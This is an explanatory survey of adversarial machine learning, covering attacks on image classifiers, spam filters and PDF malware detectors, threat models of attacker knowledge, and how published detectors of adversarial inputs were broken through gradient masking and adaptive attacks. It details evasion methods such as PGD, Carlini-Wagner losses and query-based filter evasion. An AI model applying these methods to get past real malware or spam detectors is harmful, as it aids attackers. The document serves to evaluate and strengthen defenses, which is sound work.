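# Attacker knowledge, adaptive attacks and gradient masking in tests of machine-learning defenses

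## Adversarial examples and how a defense against them is tested

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The input is usually a photograph. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with a network that labels one picture "panda" but mislabels a second picture that a person cannot tell from the first. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For every network they studied and every image they tried, they were able to make an altered copy that looked the same to a person but that the network misclassified.

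A defense is a change to the model, or a component added to it, meant to prevent this. Researchers test a defense by attacking it and counting how often the attack fails, so the result depends on the quality of the attack as well as on the defense.

A test of a defense needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense itself, because without one there may be no experiment that could contradict the claim that the defense works. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a wrong label chosen in advance, which is harder. A white-box attacker has access to the model's internals and a black-box attacker does not, though authors draw that line in different places, and some instead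 classify attackers as having zero, limited or perfect knowledge. All these attacks are made on a finished model, and *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) distinguishes them from attacks that corrupt the training data.

### Classifiers and input gradients

To an image classifier, a picture is a list of numbers, one brightness value per pixel (three per pixel for a color image), usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The network turns this list into one score for each class it can recognize. These scores are the logits, written $Z(x)$. A function called softmax then converts them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

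$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

Researchers treat the results as probabilities, and the label is the class with the largest one. The ratio between two classes' probabilities depends only on the gap between their logits. If one class's logit is higher than another's by 1, its probability is about 2.7 times as large, and if it is higher by 20, its probability is nearly 500 million times as large.

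Most of the experiments use one of three public datasets. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 color images, each 32 by 32 pixels, of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and airplanes. ImageNet holds much larger photographs in 1,000 classes and is the hardest of the three.

A loss function measures how wrong the network's output is. The common choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training computes how the loss changes with each of the network's parameters and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. An attacker instead keeps the parameters fixed and computes how the loss changes with each pixel. This gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the input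 $x$, written $\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $y$ for the correct label. For each pixel, the gradient gives the direction (brighter or darker) in which the loss rises, and how steeply. Backpropagation, the algorithm used in training, computes it efficiently.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why tiny changes to pixels can flip a label. A linear model multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the products. If the weights have average size $m$ and an attacker moves every value by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum rises by $\epsilon m n$. The effect grows with the number of values, even though no single value moves by more than $\epsilon$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so with $\epsilon = 0.031$ the sum rises by about $95m$,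 whereas changing one value from 0 to 1 typically shifts it by about $m$. Goodfellow et al. argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

### The perturbation budget

The perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, is the largest change to the input that the threat model allows. An input $x'$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if the model gives $x'$ a wrong label and $D(x, x') \le \epsilon$, where $D$ is a distance measure.

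Under the L-infinity distance, $D$ is the largest change to any single value in the image. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) use a budget of 0.031, which they equate with 8/256, for most of the CIFAR-10 defenses they attack. Image files commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets the attacker raise or lower every value by up to about 8. A red value of 120, for example, can become anything from 112 to 128. Some papers write the same budget as $\epsilon = 8$.

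The L2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. Limiting it restricts the total change but lets the attacker change some values more than others. Turning one greyscale pixel from black to white is a distance of 1.0 under both L2 and L-infinity. Shifting every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.031 is a distance of 0.031 under L-infinity but about 1.7 under L2. Papers also use different scales. Athalye and colleagues normalize L2 distance by the number of pixels, so their L2 limit of 0.005 is not comparable with that 1.7.

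Both measures only approximate what a person would notice. Carlini and colleagues call the threat model built on them highly limited, but argue for keeping it because it is precise and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. In malware detection, the changes may not need to be small, because the altered program only has to get past the detector and still do its damage.

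Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after an attack that stays within the budget. Ideally, the attack would find the worst allowed change to each image, but there are too many to check. A single CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, each with up to 17 possible settings, so it has up to $17^{3072}$ allowed variants, a number with 3,780 digits. Researchers instead run an optimizer and use the worst variant it finds.

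### Three standard attacks

The fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow and his co-authors, takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

The fast gradient sign method changes every input value by the full budget $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to make one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits. The method is fast, but it computes the gradient only at the original image and uses it for the whole step to the edge of the budget. Carlini and colleagues warn against using it as the only test, because it was designed to demonstrate the linearity of networks and many defenses stop it almost perfectly.

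Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start PGD from a random point within the budget and can repeat it from other points in case one run finds only a weak attack. On a defended MNIST network, accuracy fell from 93.2% with 40 steps from one starting point to 89.3% with 100 steps from each of 20 starting points.

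The attack by Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turns the problem around. PGD takes the budget as given and pushes the loss up; their L2 attack looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen label $t$. It minimizes

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

The left-hand term is the squared distance from the original. The right-hand term contains the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit, which is negative once the target is ahead. The constant $c$ sets the relative weight of the two terms, and the attack finds it by binary search. If $c$ is too small, the label never changes, and if it is too large, the optimizer produces an image far from the original.

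The confidence parameter $\kappa$ sets how far the target class's logit must exceed the largest other logit. With $\kappa = 0$, any lead is enough, so the optimizer finds images that only just cross into the target class. With $\kappa = 20$, the lead must reach 20, which usually requires a larger change to the image but makes the example more likely to work on other models.

### Attacking one model by way of another

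Transferability is the tendency of adversarial examples made for one model to fool another. Szegedy and colleagues measured it on MNIST in 2013. Examples made for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units produced a 20.3% error rate on a separately trained network with layers of 100 units. Random noise with a larger average distortion produced no errors on the second network, so the shape of the perturbation mattered and its size did not explain the result. Examples made for the second network produced an error rate of only 6.6% on the first.

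An attacker can exploit this without seeing inside the target by training a surrogate model, running a white-box attack on it, and feeding the resulting examples to the target. A high $\kappa$ makes the examples more likely to transfer. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST models on separate halves of the training data and found that the share of examples that transferred rose steadily with $\kappa$, reaching nearly 100% at a $\kappa$ of about 20.

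### Defenses that reject inputs

Some defenses aim to give an altered image its correct label. A detector only has to identify the image as altered and reject it, which is easier in theory. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) describes researchers turning to detectors after most attempts at correct classification had failed.

To get past a detector, an attacker needs an image that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts as natural. Counting the attacks a detector catches is not enough to evaluate it, since a detector that refuses every image would catch them all and be useless. Carlini and colleagues therefore suggest plotting a ROC curve, which shows the share of attacks caught against the share of ordinary images wrongly refused as the refusal threshold varies.

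### What a failed attack can mean

Athalye and colleagues point out that one working attack shows a defense is broken, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Mathematical proof can sometimes show this, but only for particular inputs, and the computation is often infeasible even for networks of modest size. Without a proof, defenders have to rely on failed attacks as evidence.

An attack may fail because the model is robust, because the attacker did not know enough, or because the optimizer got stuck before reaching an adversarial example that exists. The reported robust accuracy can be the same in all three cases.

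Mądry and colleagues defended a CIFAR-10 network by adversarial training, which means training it on adversarial examples (here made with PGD) with their correct labels. They then attacked the same network in several ways, always with a budget of 8 levels out of 255.

| Attack | Model that supplied the gradients | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps | Copy trained without the defense | 86.0% |
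| PGD, 7 steps | Separately trained copy with the defense | 64.2% |
| Fast gradient sign | The defended network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The defended network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The defended network itself | 45.8% |

An evaluator who ran only the attack built on the undefended copy would have reported a nearly invulnerable model. The same seven-step attack run directly on the defended network reduced accuracy to 50.0%, so most of the apparent robustness came from the attacker's lack of access to that network. Better optimization also lowered accuracy. With the same access, 20-step PGD left it ten points lower than the one-step attack did.

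An optimizer can do far worse than that, even against an undefended network. Carlini and Wagner tested their attack objective on an undefended MNIST network, using either logits or softmax probabilities. With randomly chosen target labels and one method of keeping pixel values within the valid range, the logit version succeeded on every image and the probability version on 44%. The failures came from the search rather than from any special robustness in the network. Probabilities vary over several orders of magnitude during the search, so no single value of $c$ works throughout. A defense can cause similar trouble by giving the attacker useless gradients, which is called gradient masking.

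The 45.8% is an upper bound on the true figure, since a better attack could only lower it. To check whether PGD was getting stuck, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a few images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would do little better, but conceded that PGD could have missed isolated points with much higher loss.

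## What attackers were assumed to know before deep learning

Nine years before Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples for neural networks, researchers studying spam filters were writing down what they assumed an attacker knew. They were dealing with real spammers, who inserted innocent words into their messages, broke up suspicious words with punctuation, and switched to new tricks whenever filter designers caught up.

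### A spammer with complete information

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modeled this contest as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter was a naive Bayes classifier, the standard choice for spam at the time. For each feature of a message, such as the presence of a particular word, it compares how common the feature is in spam and in legitimate mail, takes the logarithm of the ratio, and adds up the results:

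$$\log\frac{P(+\mid x)}{P(-\mid x)} = \log\frac{P(+)}{P(-)} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(x_i\mid +)}{P(x_i\mid -)}$$

Here $+$ means spam, $-$ means legitimate and $x_i$ is the $i$-th feature of message $x$. The filter blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. A spammer who knows the terms of the sum can calculate how to get under the threshold. If a message is 5 over and certain innocent words each lower the total by 2, adding three of them is enough. When some changes are more burdensome to the spammer than others, finding the least burdensome combination is harder, and Dalvi and colleagues gave an algorithm that approximates it to any desired precision.

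For this calculation, Dalvi and colleagues assume that the spammer knows the trained model, including its probabilities and features, and how much each kind of error harms the filter's owner. They concede that this is unlikely in practice but argue that each side could usually make a rough guess about the other.

Dalvi and colleagues then built a second, "adversary-aware" filter that accounts for the attack. Given a message that looks legitimate, it computes which spam messages the spammer would have turned into exactly this one, and counts their probabilities as evidence of spam. They compared the two filters on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The results below are for a setting in which blocking a legitimate message is treated as ten times as bad as letting a spam message through.

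| Spammer's method | Spam missed by the standard filter (of 481) | Spam missed by the adversary-aware filter (of 481) |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | – |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add words totaling up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words got every spam message past the standard filter. The adversary-aware filter missed about as many spam messages as the standard filter had before the attack, and it blocked no legitimate mail in either word-adding test.

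However, the spammer in this test did not know about the second filter. Dalvi and colleagues assume that the spammer believes the filter was designed without any attack in mind, so the spammer plans every change against the original naive Bayes model. The second filter was designed using an exact description of the spammer's method. The table therefore does not show how well that filter would work against someone who planned around it, which Dalvi and colleagues list as future work.

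They did let the spammer adapt to the filter to some extent, by repeating the game. After each round, the spammer trained a new naive Bayes model on the decisions of the filter in use and attacked that model. The adversary-aware filter did better than a standard one in every round, but its performance kept alternating between two values. The words that the spammer added soon appeared in so much spam that they no longer made a message look legitimate, so the spammer stopped using them, and they then became useful again. Even in the repeated game, the spammer treated the filter as an ordinary naive Bayes model and did not use its actual design.

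### A spammer who learns by sending messages

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and argued that real attackers have to combine prior knowledge with observation and experiment. Their attacker can submit any message to the filter and see whether it gets through, for example by mailing it to a test account. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes. The goal is to get a particular spam message through with as few changes as possible, which doesn't require reconstructing the whole filter.

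For features that are either present or absent, such as words, the attack works as follows:

1. Start from the legitimate message and list every difference between it and the desired spam. Each difference counts as one change to the spam.
2. Undo the changes one at a time, keeping each reversal if the filter still passes the message.
3. Try replacing two of the remaining changes with one different change, again keeping the result if it passes.
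4. Repeat until no step shortens the list.

Lowd and Meek proved that, against a linear filter, this attack never ends with more than twice the minimum number of changes. Suppose a passing message existed with fewer than half as many changes as the current one. Its most helpful change would have to do more than the two least helpful changes in the current message combined, so step 3 would still have a replacement to make. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features. But Lowd and Meek also showed that determining whether a given word can ever affect the filter's decision is NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. An attacker can therefore find an efficient way past a filter without being able to work out how the filter decides.

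They tested the attack on two linear filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model, which set their word weights differently. Each filter was trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages and used almost 290,000 features. The attacker could change only words from a list.

| Filter | Words available to the attacker | Median changes | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 261,000 |
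| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common words | 34 | 25,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 dictionary words | 10 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common words | 12 | 10,000 |

More than half of the attacks came within 17% of the lowest possible cost, and the worst exceeded it by 50%. These figures exclude the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum entropy runs that could not start because the attacker found no word in the body of the two starting messages that changed the filter's decision. Lowd and Meek expected that a different pair of messages would usually solve this.

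Ten thousand test messages are hard to send without attracting attention, but Lowd and Meek had designed the algorithm to be easy to analyze and expected that knowledge of spam would greatly reduce the number. Queries replace knowledge of the filter's weights, but the attacker still has a list of words the filter uses and needs to know what kind of filter it is, because the guarantee holds only for linear filters.

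### Knowledge in the early taxonomies

By 2006 there were enough attacks on learning systems for researchers to start classifying them. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, used three axes:

- **Influence:** whether the attacker alters the training data or only probes and exploits the finished system.
- **Specificity:** whether the attacker cares about one particular input or would be satisfied with any of a broad class.
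- **Security violation:** whether the attacker wants harmful inputs to get through, or wants so many errors that the system becomes unusable.

Barreno and colleagues discuss attacker knowledge separately, when they consider whether a defender can hide a classifier's decision boundary, the border between the inputs it accepts and those it rejects. An attacker who does not know what type of boundary to expect might need a number of probes proportional to the size of the input space, but one who knows the learning algorithm might need only a few well-chosen probes. Barreno and colleagues assume that attackers know the algorithm, and they doubt that keeping the training data secret helps much. They list as open problems whether full knowledge makes every attack on a finished system trivial and which attacks remain possible with no knowledge.

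Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, kept the three axes and made the attacker's knowledge a fixed assumption. They assumed that the attacker knows the training algorithm and, in many cases, has partial or complete information about the training data. They preferred overestimating attackers to underestimating them. This is cautious, but an evaluator who holds knowledge fixed cannot find out how much an attack's success depends on it.

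*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) uses the same three axes and has a separate section on the attacker's knowledge, which it divides into knowledge of the learning algorithm, the features and the data. It cites Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key becomes known, but warns that assuming an attacker who knows everything may make a test too pessimistic.

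Huang and colleagues also varied the attacker's knowledge in an experiment on a system that detected unusual traffic in a large computer network. The system learned what was normal from each week's traffic. The attacker added junk traffic during training so that a later attack, flooding one route through the network, would escape detection. An "uninformed" attacker added the junk at random, a "locally informed" one could see the traffic on the link where the junk entered, and a "globally informed" one knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic. No real attacker could know that much, but Huang and colleagues included this case to find the limits of the attack. With an average traffic increase of 10%, the locally informed attacker raised the share of floods that went undetected from 3.67% to 28%. This attack corrupts the training data, but attacks on a finished classifier can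 also be compared by what the attacker knows.

### Goal, knowledge and capability

Biggio, Fumera and Roli proposed a general attacker model with three parts, which are the attacker's knowledge, goal and capability. The goal is what the attacker wants, such as getting a malicious file classified as legitimate. Capability covers what the attacker can change and by how much. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) explains that a designer who has specified all three can write the attacker's strategy as an optimization problem, then simulate the attack before deploying the system.

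Biggio, Corona and colleagues applied the model to evasion in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 paper that they reposted in 2017. They list five things an attacker might know and use them to define two types of attacker.

| What the attacker might know | Perfect knowledge | Limited knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Not part of the definition | No, but can collect similar data |
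| Features | Yes | Yes |
| Type of learning algorithm | Yes | Yes |
| Trained parameters | Yes | No |
| Feedback (the classifier's labels for chosen inputs) | Not needed | Used where available |

The limited-knowledge attacker trains a surrogate model on similar data and attacks the surrogate. If the attacker can get the real classifier to label samples, the attacker trains the surrogate on those labels, so that it copies the classifier's mistakes too. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) had already pointed out that a real attacker could use a surrogate dataset from the same source instead of the actual training data. Their attacker knew the training data, an assumption they called generally unrealistic.

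### The attack objective

The classifiers in the 2013 paper compute a score $g(x)$, which is higher for inputs that look more malicious, and compare it with a threshold. An attacker could stop as soon as the score falls below the threshold, but the defender could then catch the altered file by moving the threshold slightly. Biggio and colleagues therefore have the attacker push the score as low as possible within a distance limit:

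$$\min_x \; \hat g(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i:\,y_i^c=-1} k\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x,x_0)\le d_{\max}$$

Here $x_0$ is the original malicious input, $x$ is the altered version, and $d_{\max}$ serves as the perturbation budget. The estimated score $\hat g$ comes from the surrogate, and a perfect-knowledge attacker uses the real $g$ instead. The sum runs over the $n$ samples labeled "legitimate" ($y_i^c=-1$) that are available to the attacker. The function $k$ is large when $x$ is close to the sample $x_i$ and shrinks with distance, at a rate set by $h$. Together these terms estimate the density of legitimate samples around $x$, and $\lambda$ controls how much weight that density gets.

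The objective includes the density term because training does little to constrain the score in regions that contain no data. An optimizer that follows only the score can enter such a region and get stuck at a point that the classifier still rejects. A surrogate's output may also differ from its target's there. Rewarding density moves the search toward regions where legitimate samples are common and the score tends to be low.

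Biggio and colleagues illustrated the effect by altering a handwritten 3 until a linear classifier labeled it a 7. The altered image barely resembled a 7 with $\lambda=0$ and looked like a mixture of the two digits with $\lambda=10$. But a larger $\lambda$ makes the search less direct, so it may need more changes to reach the same score.

### The PDF malware experiment

The main experiment tested detectors of malicious code in PDF files. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords, which mark types of object, occurred in a file's internal structure. Removing an object can corrupt the file, but the PDF format makes it easy to append a new version with extra objects. Biggio and colleagues therefore let the attacker raise keyword counts but never lower them, which adds the constraint $x_0 \le x$. The distance $d$ was the number of keywords added, up to 50. Some additions are trivial,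 such as inserting comments, which raises the count of the keyword /Comment.

Biggio and colleagues used 500 malicious and 500 legitimate files, which they randomly split five times into equal halves for training and testing. The limited-knowledge attacker trained each surrogate on 100 files from the test half, labeled by the target detector. They set each detector to flag 0.5% of legitimate files by mistake, then measured the share of malicious files it missed as the attacker added more keywords.

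An attacker with perfect knowledge almost always evaded a linear support vector machine (SVM) by adding five to ten keywords. A linear SVM separates the two classes with a flat boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The gradient of its score is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the same keyword, usually /Linearized, until its count reached the allowed maximum, then moved on to the next most useful one. SVMs with curved boundaries were somewhat harder to evade.

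An attacker with a surrogate model was only slightly less likely to succeed than one with the real model, so keeping the parameters and training data secret gave these detectors very little protection. However, the surrogate attacker still had the right features, the right type of classifier, and files from the same collection as the target's training data. Feedback from the target mattered less, since Biggio and colleagues got similar results when they trained the surrogates on the true labels instead of the target's feedback.

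The choice of objective mattered much more. With $\lambda=0$, neural networks seemed far more robust than the SVMs, even against an attacker who knew everything about them. Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions in the networks' scores. Each network computes a value $h(x)$ and passes it through a sigmoid function, which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

$$g(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-h(x)}}, \qquad \nabla g(x) = g(x)\,(1-g(x))\,\nabla h(x)$$

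The factor $g(x)(1-g(x))$ is 0.25 when $h(x)=0$ but only about 0.000045 when $h(x)=10$. Small changes to a file that the network confidently classifies as malicious therefore have almost no effect on the score, and for most malicious files the search failed after a few steps.

With $\lambda=500$, the density term gave the search a direction even where the score was flat, and the same networks became much easier for both kinds of attacker to evade. Most of their apparent robustness had come from the search failing, a problem later researchers would call gradient masking. The density term also helped the perfect-knowledge attacker against one of the curved SVMs, but it made attacks on the linear SVM less successful, because following the score alone already worked there. An evaluator who tried only one value of $\lambda$ would have misjudged at least one type of classifier.

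### Knowing the classifier and knowing the defense

All five items on Biggio and colleagues' list describe the classifier or its data, and none covers whether the attacker knows about an added defense. In most of this early work the question did not come up, because the classifier was itself the defense, so an attacker who knew how the spam filter or malware detector worked already knew what they had to evade. Biggio and colleagues suggested ways to strengthen their detectors, such as adding attack samples to the training data, but did not test attacks against a strengthened version.

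Dalvi and colleagues had both an original filter and a defended one, and their spammer had complete information about the original but was unaware of the defended one. Under the three-level scheme that Carlini and Wagner introduced for detectors in 2017, that spammer would count as a zero-knowledge attacker.

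## Zero-knowledge, limited-knowledge and perfect-knowledge attackers

A detector is an extra component, so an attacker can know everything about the classifier it protects and still be unaware of the detector. Carlini and Wagner built a scheme around that possibility in 2017 and used it to retest ten published detectors of adversarial images. Writing $F$ for the classifier and $D$ for the detector, they defined three attackers:

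- The zero-knowledge attacker makes adversarial examples for the undefended classifier $F$ and does not know that $D$ is in place.
- The limited-knowledge attacker knows which kind of detector protects $F$ and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data.
- The perfect-knowledge attacker knows the kind of detector and its parameters, and can use them to try to fool $F$ and $D$ at the same time.

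The zero-knowledge attacker knows nothing about the defense, but in the experiments it still runs a white-box attack on $F$, using the model's gradients. The limited-knowledge attacker also has full access to $F$ whenever $F$ and $D$ are separate models, because Carlini and Wagner wanted to measure how much security the detector adds.

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner credited all three attackers to the 2013 evasion paper by Biggio and colleagues. That paper defines only the perfect-knowledge and limited-knowledge attackers, both of whom know what kind of system they are attacking. The zero-knowledge attacker seems to be Carlini and Wagner's addition, although the spammer that Dalvi and colleagues simulated in 2004 was in the same position. The limited-knowledge attacker also changed, from one who lacked the classifier's parameters in 2013 to one who lacked the detector's in 2017.

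### How the three tests depend on one another

In the zero-knowledge test, the evaluator attacks $F$ alone and counts how many of the resulting images the detector $D$ flags. If $D$ misses many of them, it fails against all three attackers, because attackers who know about the detector can run the same attack.

If $D$ catches the images, the evaluator runs the perfect-knowledge test next. This requires a new loss function that is low only when $F$ gives the wrong label and $D$ accepts the image. If a strong attack using that loss also fails, the limited-knowledge test is unnecessary, because the limited-knowledge attacker has the same task and less information.

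The limited-knowledge test is therefore informative only if the zero-knowledge attack failed and the perfect-knowledge attack succeeded. In that case, it shows whether the defense works while its parameters stay secret. The attacker trains a surrogate in the same way as the real system, on separate data of similar size and quality, then attacks the real system with adversarial examples built against the surrogate.

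Knowing more cannot make an attacker weaker, because an attacker can ignore the extra knowledge. But a specific attack that uses more knowledge can still be weaker, for example if the evaluator knows everything about the defense but chooses a poor loss function. The failure of that perfect-knowledge attack is then little evidence that the defense is robust.

Passing only the zero-knowledge test is even weaker evidence that a defense is robust. Biggio and Roli (2017) recount in *Wild Patterns* that Šrndić and Laskov published a detector of malicious PDF files in 2013 and attacked it with the most aggressive evasion strategy they could think of. The attack worked for only 0.025% of the malicious files against an SVM with a curved boundary. Šrndić and Laskov had no rigorous explanation, but guessed that the SVM's nonlinear transformation was too hard for an attacker to invert.

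Biggio and Roli reply that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple to fool nonlinear ones. An attacker can use the gradient to find which features matter to a nonlinear classifier, without inverting anything. Šrndić and Laskov themselves later used a gradient attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable too.

### One detector under all three tests

Grosse and colleagues proposed a detector in 2017 that is part of the classifier itself. They gave the network an additional class for adversarial examples, so that an MNIST classifier has eleven possible answers instead of ten. The defender builds it as follows:

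1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Make an adversarial example from every training image.
3. Add these examples to the training data with the label "adversarial", and train a new classifier on the combined set.

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt this detector, using their own L2 attack in step 2. They then simulated a zero-knowledge attacker by running the same attack on the ordinary classifier from step 1, with test images that were not used to train the detector. The new classifier labeled 98.5% of the resulting images as adversarial and labeled half of the rest with the correct digit, so fewer than 1% of the attacks worked.

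For the perfect-knowledge test, they only had to run the attack on the new classifier instead of the old one. The attack searches for an image whose target digit has a higher logit than every other class, including the new "adversarial" class. It succeeded on every image.

The limited-knowledge test used two defended models, each trained on a different half of the training data. The attacker had full access to the first model and tried to fool the second. The baseline was the same transfer attack between two models without the defense.

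| Attacker | Attacks that succeeded | Mean L2 distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge | Under 1% | 2.05 |
| Perfect-knowledge | 100% | 2.26 |
| Limited-knowledge | 98% | 5.3 |
| Transfer attack, no defense on either model | 98% | 5.1 |

The detector raised the distortion a perfect-knowledge attacker needed by only 10%. For scale, switching four MNIST pixels from black to white is a distortion of 2.0, and switching five is a distortion of 2.24. The limited-knowledge attacker needed more than twice as much distortion as the perfect-knowledge attacker, but almost all of that was needed to transfer an example between models even without the detector, which added only 4%.

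The 98.5% was a correct measurement, but the network had learned to recognize the kind of example that this attack produces for an undefended classifier. The new network accepted other adversarial examples as ordinary digits, and these were only slightly farther from the originals.

### Detectors that are separate networks

Gong and colleagues left the classifier unchanged and trained a second network to tell natural images from adversarial ones. On MNIST it identified 98% of the zero-knowledge attacker's examples. A perfect-knowledge attacker now has two networks to fool, so Carlini and Wagner combined them into a single function $G$. Its first ten outputs are the classifier's logits, $Z_F(x)$, and its eleventh is

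$$G(x)_{11} = (Z_D(x) + 1)\cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j$$

Here $Z_D(x)$ is the detector's logit, which is positive when the detector classifies the image as adversarial. As long as the largest class logit is positive, the eleventh output exceeds it when $Z_D(x)$ is positive and falls below it when $Z_D(x)$ is negative. If $G$ gives an image a digit label, the classifier gives it the same label and the detector accepts it. An attack on $G$ therefore targets both networks at once. It succeeded on every image, at a mean distance of 2.31.

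Carlini and Wagner could have combined the two networks more simply, but they wanted $G$ to be mostly linear so that a single value of the constant $c$ in their attack would work throughout the search.

Neither of these defenses was claimed to work on CIFAR-10. When Carlini and Wagner tested them on that dataset, catching 70% of the attacks meant also flagging 40% of the natural images.

Metzen and colleagues designed their detector for CIFAR-10, and it takes its input from the classifier's inner layers instead of from the image. It detected 99% of the examples made with the fast gradient sign method or JSMA, an early attack that tries to change as few pixels as possible. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also flagged 28% of natural images. The attacker was unaware of the detector in both cases, so the drop came entirely from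 the stronger attack. A zero-knowledge test that uses a weak attack can therefore overstate how well a detector works, even against attackers who don't know it exists.

The perfect-knowledge attack on $G$ produced images that the classifier mislabeled and the detector accepted. The mean distance rose by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but a person could not tell the altered images from the originals. In a limited-knowledge test on MNIST, examples made against one copy of the detector fooled a second copy 84% of the time. Raising the confidence parameter $\kappa$ increased this rate to 98% but also increased distortion by 28%.

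### A detector that measures how typical an image is

Feinman and colleagues proposed two detectors that do not need training on adversarial examples. The first compares the values an image produces in the network's last hidden layer with the values for training images that have the same label. This gives a density estimate, $KDE(x)$, which is high when many of those training images are close by. The detector flags images with a low density.

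On CIFAR-10 this failed against the zero-knowledge attacker. In 80% of cases the adversarial example had a higher density than the natural image it came from, so no threshold could have worked. On MNIST the detector did catch the attack, and Carlini and Wagner went on to the perfect-knowledge test. They added a penalty to the attack's loss function:

$$\ell_2(x') = \max\left(-\log KDE(x') - m,\; 0\right)$$

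The constant $m$ is the median of $-\log KDE$ over the training images, so the penalty is zero once the altered image is at least as typical as the median training image. The attack first finds an adversarial example while ignoring the detector, then optimizes from that example with the penalty included. Using two phases allows a different value of $c$ in each.

In 2013, Biggio and colleagues included a similar density term in their attack to keep the search out of regions with no data. Here the attacker needs the term because the detector measures density.

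The attack evaded the detector on MNIST, but the mean distance rose from 2.05 to 3.81, a level at which people can begin to notice the changes. Hiding the training data gave no further protection. When the defender used 95% of the training data and the attacker built a density estimate from the remaining 5%, the attack succeeded at the same distance.

### Full knowledge and a poor loss function

Feinman and colleagues' second detector uses dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units. Engineers normally use dropout only during training. This detector keeps it on, runs the same image through the network $L$ times, and measures how much the answers disagree:

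$$U(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}\|F_r(x)\|^2 - \left\|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}F_r(x)\right\|^2$$

Each $F_r(x)$ is the list of class probabilities from one run, and $U(x)$ is the sum of the variances of these probabilities across runs. The detector flags the image if $U(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, on the theory that random changes to the network will change its output more for an adversarial example than for a natural image.

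With $L = 30$, the detector caught 75% of the zero-knowledge attacker's examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner then tried the approach that had worked against Gong and colleagues' detector, which adds an output that exceeds every class logit whenever $U(x)$ is above the threshold. The attack mostly failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the examples.

Carlini and Wagner looked for the reason most of these attacks failed and found that $U(x)$ depends on the probabilities rather than the logits, so the loss varied too much for any value of $c$ to work. An evaluator who hadn't looked for the cause could have truthfully reported that the detector caught most attacks by someone who knew everything about it.

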